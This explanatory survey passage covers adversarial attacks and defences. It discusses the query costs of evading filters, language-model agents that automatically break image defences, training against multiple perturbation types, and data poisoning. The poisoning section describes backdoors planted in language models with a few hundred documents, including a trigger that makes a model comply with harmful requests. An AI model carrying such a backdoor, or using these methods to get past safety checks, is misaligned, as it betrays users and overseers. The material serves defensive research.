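In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), JPEG compression used as a defence lost most of its effect once the attacker knew about it. The paper tested this and other image clean-ups that need little compute on pictures of web pages that AI agents read, a different task from labelling photographs. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Both figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages.

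### The price of a flagged query

An attacker who has no weights can still send images to a classifier and watch which ones it accepts. The first attack to work from labels alone needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones cut this by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers have been counting the wrong thing. When a platform's filter flags an upload as forbidden, the platform may throttle or close the account, whereas an accepted upload costs almost nothing. They write the attacker's bill as

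$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where the Qs count queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They then measured existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the label the attacker wanted to escape as the forbidden one. In every case, the classifier flagged about half or more of the queries. An attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries at a budget of 8/255, of which 244 were flagged. HopSkipJump, another common attack, needed 3,591, of which 1,789 were flagged.

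Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs another dollar. Queries alone would cost $0.33 per image for RayS and $3.59 for HopSkipJump. Flags would raise those totals to about $244 and $1,793. At $100 per flag, which is conceivable if each flag closes an established account, RayS would cost more than $24,000 per image.

Attackers can also adapt to these prices. The quickest way to locate a decision boundary is to repeatedly halve the range that contains it, but about half of those queries get flagged. Searching more cautiously from the accepted side draws fewer flags but takes more queries overall. Debenedetti and colleagues' cautious version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, which would reduce the $244 bill to between about $98 and $116. It also worked on a commercial filter for explicit images, where it drew 2.2 times fewer flags than the original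 RayS.

The trade-off is much worse for the attacker when changes to the input are limited by L2 distance. The most cautious L2 attack reduced flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flag costs the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

A platform can therefore make an attack much more expensive without making its classifier any more robust. The same penalties also affect users whose harmless pictures the filter flags by mistake, so the platform can't raise them without limit. They also do little against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and sends only the finished version, or one who owns the device running the classifier. For example, a motorist can test a thousand altered signs on their own car without risking suspension.

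### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each attack must be tuned to a particular defence. Five years later, two of them helped create AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures how far language models can automate the work. If the models become good at it, breaking a defence could take almost no human labour.

To build it, Carlini and colleagues filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct image defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, often because it depended on obsolete software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten real defences to be as easy to analyse as possible.

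A language model receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and can write and run programs. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of what it was on unaltered images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four stages: run the defence, make its gradient usable, try a one-step attack, then try a multi-step one.

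With this agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only about 13% of the real defences. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 of the 51 real defences. In the final version, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Several agents combined broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

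Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures on the 51 real defences, 29 came before any attack had begun, in two stages that are largely software work. It got 31 defences running in the required form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. One-step attacks then worked on 13 and repeated attacks on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

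The attempts cost between $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. At a 13% success rate, the lower figure comes to about $4 for each real defence broken. This excludes the time experts spent building the agent and getting the old code to run, which they had to do only once.

The success rates may overstate the models' ability, since some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, although supplying the relevant attack paper did not help much. The rates may also understate it, since no attacker could reach 100% if some of the defences are robust by this measure. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues would count as unbroken, because its accuracy under attack is just over half of its clean accuracy.

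The published scores also cover only older models. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no results for 2026 models appear to have been published. Many of the failures came from trouble handling unfamiliar code, which newer models do better, so 37% is probably too low for the best current systems.

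### The same tool in the defender's hands

A defender can run the same agent before publishing or deploying a defence, and at a few dollars per attempt, there is little reason not to. This would also reduce the attacker's advantage of moving second, because the defender could still change the design after a successful attack.

An attacker can easily confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered images, but a defender learns less from a failed one. If an agent catches 37% of weak defences, it misses the other 63%, and the defender can't tell those from strong ones.

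Automated tests can also repeat the errors of manual ones. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has AI agents audit classifiers, some of them hardened. Its main gradient test is the one-step attack, and the hardened classifiers were also trained on one-step examples, so a good score is little evidence that they resist the repeated-step attack. *Auto-ART* reports that no single procedure yet covers fixed defences, randomised defences and systems that combine images and text, so someone still has to choose the right test for each.

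## Training against many kinds of noise at once

Adversarial training survived the attacks that broke most other defences, but it protects only against the kinds of changes the defender chose to train against. The leading RobustBench networks were trained against faint noise, so their training didn't cover rotated images, large changes to a few pixels, or added fog.

### How little carries over

Training on one kind of distortion gives a network little protection against others, even when nobody is attacking it. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. Both look like static to a person,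 but training on the first did not prepare a network for the second.

Hardened networks show the same weakness. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained each network against attacks in one norm, then attacked it in three. The last column gives the union accuracy, the share of images a network still labels correctly when the attacker may pick whichever of the three attack types works best on each image.

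| Images | Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | L-infinity | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Digits (MNIST) | L2 | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Digits (MNIST) | L1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | L-infinity | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | L2 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |

The L1 budget for digits was 10, enough to turn ten of the 784 pixels from black to white. The first network in the table withstood noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel, but an attacker who could make a few large changes fooled it on nearly every digit.

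Rotating and shifting digits can fool a network trained to resist noise. In Tramèr and Boneh (2019), *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, a network trained against L-infinity noise classified 91.4% of digits correctly under that attack. When the attacker could instead rotate a digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to about 0.2%. A second network, trained on rotated and shifted digits, reached 94.6% accuracy against those changes but 0.0% against the noise.

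More protection carried over on photographs. The CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity noise resisted L2 attacks better than L-infinity attacks, because the L2 budget was small. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, allows a change of only 0.009 to each, well within the 0.03 the network had trained on.

Some attacks fool hardened networks without using gradients. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co and colleagues (2018) fooled adversarially trained ImageNet models with the kind of computed texture that graphics artists use for smoke and marble. A few settings determine the whole pattern, so an attacker who can see only a model's outputs has little to search through.

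### Sixty million settings

If training against one kind of noise protects only against that kind, a defender might have to train against every combination separately, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as types are added. With ten types of noise, each absent or present at one of five strengths, there are six options per type and 6¹⁰ − 1 = 60,466,175 combinations, excluding the unaltered image.

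The order also matters. Blurring a speckled photograph smooths the speckle away, while speckling a blurred one leaves it sharp. If every order of the same noises counts separately, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{10!}{(10-k)!}\,5^k \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13}$$

Showing a network all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at each of the 60 million unordered settings would take about 3 trillion images. The best network on RobustBench trained on 500 million, which cost an estimated $2,900 in compute. At the same cost per image, covering the unordered settings once would cost about $17.5 million, and covering every order about $13 trillion.

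However, the count doesn't by itself rule out the defence. A budget of 8 grey levels lets most of the numbers in an image take 17 values, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Adversarial training gives substantial protection against this set with about ten attack steps per image, because it searches for a bad case instead of listing them all.

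Searching over strengths can reduce the count in the same way. If the attack used in training can use any strength up to a limit, the defender doesn't need a separate session for each of the five strengths. That leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of the ten types. If resisting each type alone were enough to resist any mixture, the defender would need only ten sessions.

Training on the worst of ten types is affordable. By the earlier count, an update against k types takes about 3 + 20k forward passes. That is 23 for one type and 203 for ten, nearly nine times as many, so the $2,900 run would cost roughly $25,000. Compute is therefore a minor obstacle, provided that one network can resist all ten types and that mixtures add little.

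Training against the strongest noise to cover all weaker noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained small CIFAR-10 networks against three norms and varied the L-infinity budget. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.3% with a limit of 2 grey levels to 65.0% with a limit of 16.

### When resisting one noise means failing another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no classifier can resist two types of noise at once. Their proof uses a simple statistical model in which each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The label and the strong feature are each +1 or −1, and they usually match. Each weak feature varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of η times the label, where η is small and proportional to 1/√d.

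In an invented case with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the weak features of an input labelled +1 add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Their sum has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, so a classifier could rely on either the sum or the strong feature.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. But the attacker can also lower all the weak features by 0.06 each, which moves their sum from 300 to −300, the sum an input with the opposite label would have. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, but can use the same budget to change the strong feature from +1 to −1.

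A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the first attacker and fails against the second, while one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. No clever combination helps. Consider a positive input after the L-infinity attack. Its strong feature usually points to +1 and its weak features look negative. A negative input after the L1 attack has a flipped strong feature, which now usually points to +1, and weak features that look negative. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If R is the error rate under each attack, then

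$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\infty} + R_{1}\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that ignores the input and always outputs +1 does equally well.

Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L-infinity noise and small movements of the image. If the features form a grid, shifting the grid hides the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can resist this by ignoring every position that the strong feature might reach, but that leaves only the weak features, which faint noise can override.

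The theorem shows that such conflicts can exist but gives little indication of how severe they are in photographs. In the model, nothing in an input survives both attacks. Real images may contain something that does, since people can usually read a digit whether it is noisy, slightly turned or missing a few pixels. Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple distributions do not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

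### Half of the digits

They then measured the conflict on real images. For each training image, they computed an attack of every type and trained the network either on the most damaging one or on all of them. With L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks on MNIST, the network's union accuracy was only 52%, which was surprising because researchers had come to regard these digits as easy to defend.

Part of the failure came from a hidden gradient, the same fault that broke the rounding defences, though here it arose unintentionally. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The network's first layer learned to ignore any pixel below a brightness of about 0.3, so L-infinity noise of up to 0.3 could not activate it. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a single pixel past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so the gradient attacks used in training could not discover this. The training loss fell,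 but the network remained easy to fool with attacks that don't use gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead, but these are expensive.

On photographs, training against a second type of noise lowered accuracy moderately. Separate CIFAR-10 networks, each trained against one type, reached 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity noise of 4 grey levels and 66.2% against L1 noise. A single network can't be expected to beat the lower figure when the attacker can choose either type. One trained on the worse of the two reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below that figure.

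The same images also tended to fail under both attacks. The network's accuracy averaged 64.1% across the two types, so its union accuracy would have been about 41% if failures under each had been independent. This overlap helps defenders because each additional type exposes fewer new errors than it would if failures were independent.

These networks labelled all of their attacked training images correctly, so they were large enough to fit both types of noise, but they made errors on new images. More data might therefore close part of the gap, as with single-type training, although the theorem allows for conflicts that no amount of data can remove.

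### Attackers who mix

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses only one type of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two types in the same image and splits the permitted amount between them, for example by using 40% of the permitted rotation and 60% of the permitted noise.

An attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms against a linear classifier. If the first attack at full strength lowers the score by A and the second by B, a mixture with a share β of the first lowers it by βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. Rotation differs because, in the statistical model, a small shift moves the strong feature off the weight meant for it about as effectively as a large one, so the attacker can keep most of the budget for noise.

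The trained networks behaved much as this predicts:

| Images | Types | Attacker picks one | Attacker mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity and L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise and movement | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | L-infinity noise and movement | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Resisting each of the ten types of noise therefore doesn't protect a network against all 1,023 combinations. It gives nearly enough protection against some mixtures, but others need a separate defence. These tests also understate the damage possible under the counting argument, because the attacker had to divide one budget between two types of noise. An attacker who could use both at full strength would do at least as much damage.

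In *Towards compositional adversarial robustness*, Hsiung and colleagues (2023) combine L-infinity noise with changes such as rotation and a shift in hue. Their attack searches for the most damaging settings and order, so a defender can train against such mixtures without listing them. An earlier benchmark by the same group, CARBEN, uses similar combinations. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) object that CARBEN applies each rotation and colour shift equally to the whole image, which makes these changes weaker than existing attacks that distort or recolour each pixel separately. Good results on CARBEN may therefore be a poor guide to how well a classifier would resist a determined attacker.

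### Cheaper attacks, slightly better networks

Later research has tried to train against several norms with less computing or fewer lost points. Maini and colleagues noticed that the separate attacks waste information, since each explores only its own kind of change. Their method, multi steepest descent, merges them into one search:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Take three trial steps from there, one suited to each norm. The L-infinity step moves every pixel equally, the L2 step moves each in proportion to its slope, and the L1 step moves only the pixels with the steepest slopes. Pull each result back within its own budget.
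3. Run the network on all three and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from the new image.

This raised union accuracy on MNIST to 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for Maini and colleagues' own version of worst-of-three training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the better of the two older strategies. It also depended less on finding the right training settings. About 40% of the settings they tried on MNIST gave more than 50% accuracy, whereas only 10% of the settings for worst-of-three training gave more than 40%.

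The advantage on photographs disappeared in a later comparison. Jiang and Singh list results for the same small network design under AutoAttack, with limits of 8 grey levels for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They took the accuracies of the rival methods from earlier work by Croce and Hein, but measured the training times themselves, in seconds per pass through the training data on a single graphics processor.

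| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | Union | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three norms, at random | 83.9% | 40.7% | 40.4% | |
| All three, averaged | 84.6% | 40.8% | 40.1% | |
| L-infinity or L1, at random | 82.2% | 42.7% | 42.4% | 78 |
| Worst of three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 219 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 43.9% | |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 157 |

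Worst-of-three training takes 2.8 times as long as drawing one attack at random, close to the 2.7 expected from the number of forward passes, and raises union accuracy by less than two points. RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over worst-of-three training is no larger than the spread between repeated runs, so its real advantage is taking about 30% less time.

RAMP saves time by attacking with only two of the three norms. Jiang and Singh choose the two whose permitted changes fill the largest volumes, here L-infinity and L1, because a network that resists both kinds of attack mostly resists L2 attacks too. For images that the network labels correctly under the first attack, they add a penalty when it gives different answers to the two attacked versions. They also mix in part of the update from ordinary training, wherever it points in roughly the same direction as the adversarial update.

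The accuracy lost by training against extra norms varies a lot between networks. A small network of the same design, trained by Jiang and Singh against L-infinity noise alone, had an L-infinity accuracy of 47.4% and a clean accuracy of 84.2%. RAMP's network scored 1.4 and 3.0 points lower on these measures but resisted noise in all three norms on 44.6% of images, which is a good trade if the attacker can choose among the norms.

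The trade-off was worse for a larger network. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a 70-layer network from 2020, apparently the one that ranked first on RobustBench in October of that year with 65.87% accuracy against L-infinity noise. After fine-tuning, its union accuracy was 53.3%, the highest they report for CIFAR-10, but its L-infinity accuracy had dropped to 54.7%. Part of that drop may be because they fine-tuned the network briefly instead of training it on all the norms from the start.

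On ImageNet, RAMP's best union accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for a faster method that draws one attack at random. One pass over the training images took RAMP about 23 hours on one processor, compared with 11 for the faster method. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, RAMP's fine-tuning would cost less than $70, so money is not what limits its accuracy.

Recent gains have been small. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image to the expert sub-networks that suit it. It reaches a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Multi steepest descent, a method from 2020, scored 15.21% and 35.84% in the same tests. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's framework with a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two less common sets of budgets.

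An attacker can also target the routing itself. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one type of noise, may be robust to neither type, since an attack might send an image to the wrong classifier.

### Twenty-one types

Training against three norms is still far from training against ten types of noise, let alone sixty million settings. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained against 21 types of noise, including snow, fog, blur, JPEG artefacts and a kaleidoscope effect. They started from networks already hardened against one norm and fine-tuned them for ten passes through the data.

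Attacking with every type at every step took about 47,000 seconds (13 hours), while drawing a single type each time took about 2,400 seconds (40 minutes). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely differed, at 51.5% to 52.1% for the two methods that computed every attack and 51.4% for drawing types at random. Wang and colleagues' method tracks which types have recently helped most, both against themselves and against the others, and draws those more often. It reached 51.8%, so most of the time saved comes from drawing one type at a time rather than from how that type is chosen.

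These figures are weighted averages over the 21 types, so they describe protection against random weather better than protection against an attacker, who would use whichever type works. In the three-norm comparison, randomly sampling all three norms gave union accuracy 3.6 points lower than training on the worst case. Random sampling therefore lets a defender keep compute almost constant as the list of types grows, but it loses some worst-case protection.

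Wang and colleagues also tested how training against one of the 21 types affects resistance to the others. They started from the hardened CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it briefly on one type at a time. Training on norm-limited noise improved resistance to most of the weather and texture effects, but training on most of those effects reduced resistance to norm-limited noise. Across all the pairs they measured, the losses outweighed the gains, so a defender who trains against one type after another can end up with a less resistant network than before.

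### Noise nobody trained on

No list will contain every attack, so researchers have also tested networks on attack types left out of training. Kang and colleagues (2019) began this work with *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, whose attacks include fog, snow and elastic stretching. The snow is simulated, and the attacker searches for the placement that does the most harm. The project later grew into ImageNet-UA, a larger collection of such attacks on ImageNet classifiers.

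Jiang and Singh tested several of these attacks, plus one that can change nine pixels freely, on CIFAR-10 networks trained only against norm-bounded noise. The network trained against L-infinity noise had a union accuracy of 19.1% across the six unseen attacks. Worst-of-three training raised this to 24.4%, and RAMP raised it to 26.1%. Training against more norms thus helps against attacks outside those norms, but an attacker who can choose among the six still succeeds on about three-quarters of images.

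The same test included a network designed to cope with corruptions such as random blur and bad weather. It classified 91.1% of randomly corrupted images correctly, compared with 75.5% for RAMP, but its union accuracy against the six attacks was 0.0%.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues) made the broadest comparison, testing 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Average accuracy was reasonable, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

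A worst case over 20 strengths depends heavily on where the scale ends, since a strong enough attack defeats any classifier. To allow for this, the benchmark also compares each network with the best result known for the attack in question:

$$\text{competitiveness ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of this network under the attack}}{\text{best accuracy of any network under the attack}}$$

Dai and colleagues estimate the denominator by training a network against that attack alone. If this network correctly classifies 40% of images under heavy fog and one with a general defence classifies 20%, the ratio is 50%. Low accuracy may only mean that the attack is severe, so a low ratio is better evidence of a weakness in the defence.

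### Adding a type after deployment

A defender who can't foresee every attack may still be able to respond quickly. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) describe a defender who trains a network against the attacks known at the start, deploys it, and fine-tunes it each time a new attack appears. The defender aims to keep errors low on all known attacks, but tolerates a higher error rate on a new one for a limited time.

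In the experiments, the first training run takes 100 passes through the data and each update takes ten. Suppose a defender starts with one type of attack and adds nine more over the years. Retraining from scratch after each discovery, on the worst of all known types, would take about 26 times as much computing as fine-tuning on one sampled attack per batch.

Fine-tuning a network on a new attack can weaken its protection against old ones, a risk that retraining avoids. Jiang and Singh found that a network hardened against L-infinity noise lost much of that protection after a single pass of fine-tuning on L1 attacks.

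To limit the forgetting, Dai and colleagues bound the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Write h(x) for the scores that the network gives each label, and C₁ and C₂ for the changes that the two attacks allow. Then, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; M \cdot \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\Big[\max_{x' \in C_1}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert + \max_{x' \in C_2}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert\Big] + D$$

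M is a constant that depends on the loss function, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network's losses under the two attacks must be similar. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize the network during training for how far the attack moves its scores. They estimate this distance with a single attack step to save time.

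The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points in a sequence of L2 noise, small spatial distortions and recolouring. Estimating the penalty with random noise took less computation and worked well in the first training run, but fine-tuning needed the version based on an attack. The bound gives no guarantee against an unseen attack, because its second term depends on how far that attack moves the scores. A defender can reduce the first term and hope that the second falls with it.

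The grace period also begins only when the defender learns of the attack. Academic attackers publish their methods, so a defender can start fine-tuning the same week, but a camera operator can't fine-tune on one of Bill Swearingen's unpublished clothing patterns without having seen it.

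## Poisoned documents in training data

Adversarial training assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data. An attacker who poisons that data has to act first, which gives the defender the advantage of being able to inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage is smaller when there are hundreds of millions of documents and the defender doesn't know what to look for.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) sorts data poisoning attacks by their aim. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, while a backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that contains a chosen trigger. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends heavily on the aim.

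### A word that no honest message contains

The naive Bayes spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues used can illustrate how a model learns a backdoor. Suppose the filter trains on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 honest ones, and an attacker slips 250 extra messages into the honest pile, each containing the made-up word "zorvane". With the usual correction for words that have a count of zero, the word's weight (the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in honest mail) is

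$$\ln\left(\frac{1/10{,}002}{251/10{,}252}\right) \approx -5.5$$

Any spam message that scores below 5.5 now gets through if the sender adds the word. The filter treats mail without the word almost as before, so a defender who measures accuracy on ordinary messages will see nothing wrong. If the filter had trained on ten million messages of each type, the word's weight would still be about −5.5, because none of the extra messages contain it.

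A language model can learn a backdoor in a similar way. It is a classifier whose labels are the next tokens (words or pieces of words), and it trains by predicting each token in a document from the ones before it. A poisoned document has some ordinary text, then the trigger, then the output the attacker wants. Each such document shifts the weights slightly towards producing that output after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they never directly train the model to respond to it differently. Later training on clean text can still weaken the backdoor, because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, whereas naive Bayes keeps a separate weight for each word.

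A backdoor is useless until someone puts the trigger into the model's input. As Lu and colleagues point out, the attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the model in use.

### 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker needs more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch.

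The models came in four sizes, and the main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter (adjustable weight), a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They designed the backdoor to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Writing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers could measure it without further training.

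| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. In the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text made little difference.

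A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training from saved copies of the model and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It made no difference whether the model had already trained on a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it.

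The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so documents that an attacker scattered across the web would already be spread over many batches.

### Fifty to ninety examples in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In the poisoned examples, a trigger followed the question and the answer was in German. For all three sets, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

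They also fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the set and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a training set of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000 for the same success rate. The formula is more useful for this trend than for exact numbers, because it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the researchers report.

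The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The same rule held for a more dangerous backdoor. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger, so someone who guessed nearly the right words would probably not discover the backdoor.

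### What a finished model might forget

The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current commercial model. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but the pretraining tests used at most 40. Writing gibberish and switching to German are simple behaviours. A backdoor that made an AI agent carry out a sequence of harmful actions in one specific situation might take many more examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave this question to later work.

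The largest gap is whether a backdoor is removed by the training after pretraining that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the rate almost to zero. However, the defender in this test knew that the unwanted behaviour involved German and needed only to discover the trigger or remove the behaviour without knowing it, whereas a real defender might know neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

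The earlier results cited in the paper are mixed. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived standard assistant training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not. Another found that backdoors survived more often in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple backdoor in a model fresh from pretraining, not to a backdoor in a finished assistant.

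### When the attacker needs a share of the data

Researchers studying indiscriminate attacks usually measure poison as a share of the training set. Lu and colleagues define the attacker's budget this way, so a training set ten times as large allows ten times as many poisoned examples. If attackers need a constant share, larger training sets are harder to damage, which appears to contradict the finding about 250 documents.

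The spam filter shows how both can be true. Suppose the word "refund" appears in 10% of spam and 1% of honest mail, so it has a weight of about +2.3. To make the filter worse in general, an attacker could try to bring this weight to zero by adding honest-looking messages that contain the word. With 10,000 messages of each type, the attacker needs 1,000 extra messages. Then 1,100 of the 11,000 messages labelled honest contain the word, which is 10%, the same as in spam. With ten million messages of each type, the attacker needs a million. Every honest message without "refund" is evidence against the attacker, and that evidence grows with the data, but collecting more mail provides no such evidence about "zorvane".

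The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends on how many clean examples contradict them. Almost no clean examples contradict a made-up trigger, but the number that contradict poison aimed at a common word or a familiar kind of image grows with the training set. A backdoor triggered by a common phrase could also need more poisoned examples as the training set grows, though an attacker has little reason to choose such a trigger.

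An indiscriminate attack also takes more computing and more knowledge. Lu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\, L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the poison and D_v is a set of examples held back for testing. The defender trains on D_tr and D_p together to get weights w*. The attacker chooses D_p to maximize the loss of w* on D_v. This reverses the order in adversarial training, where the attacker's maximization is nested inside the defender's minimization.

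To improve the poisoned examples, the attacker has to work out how changing them would change the trained model's weights. This is much harder than computing the gradient of a fixed network. Earlier methods computed poisoned examples one at a time, which is too slow for large datasets. Lu and colleagues train a second network that produces tens of thousands at once, and report that their attack runs at least ten times as fast as earlier ones. For this attack, the attacker must know the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Attackers who know only the data can use simpler methods such as swapping labels, but these often fail against deep networks.

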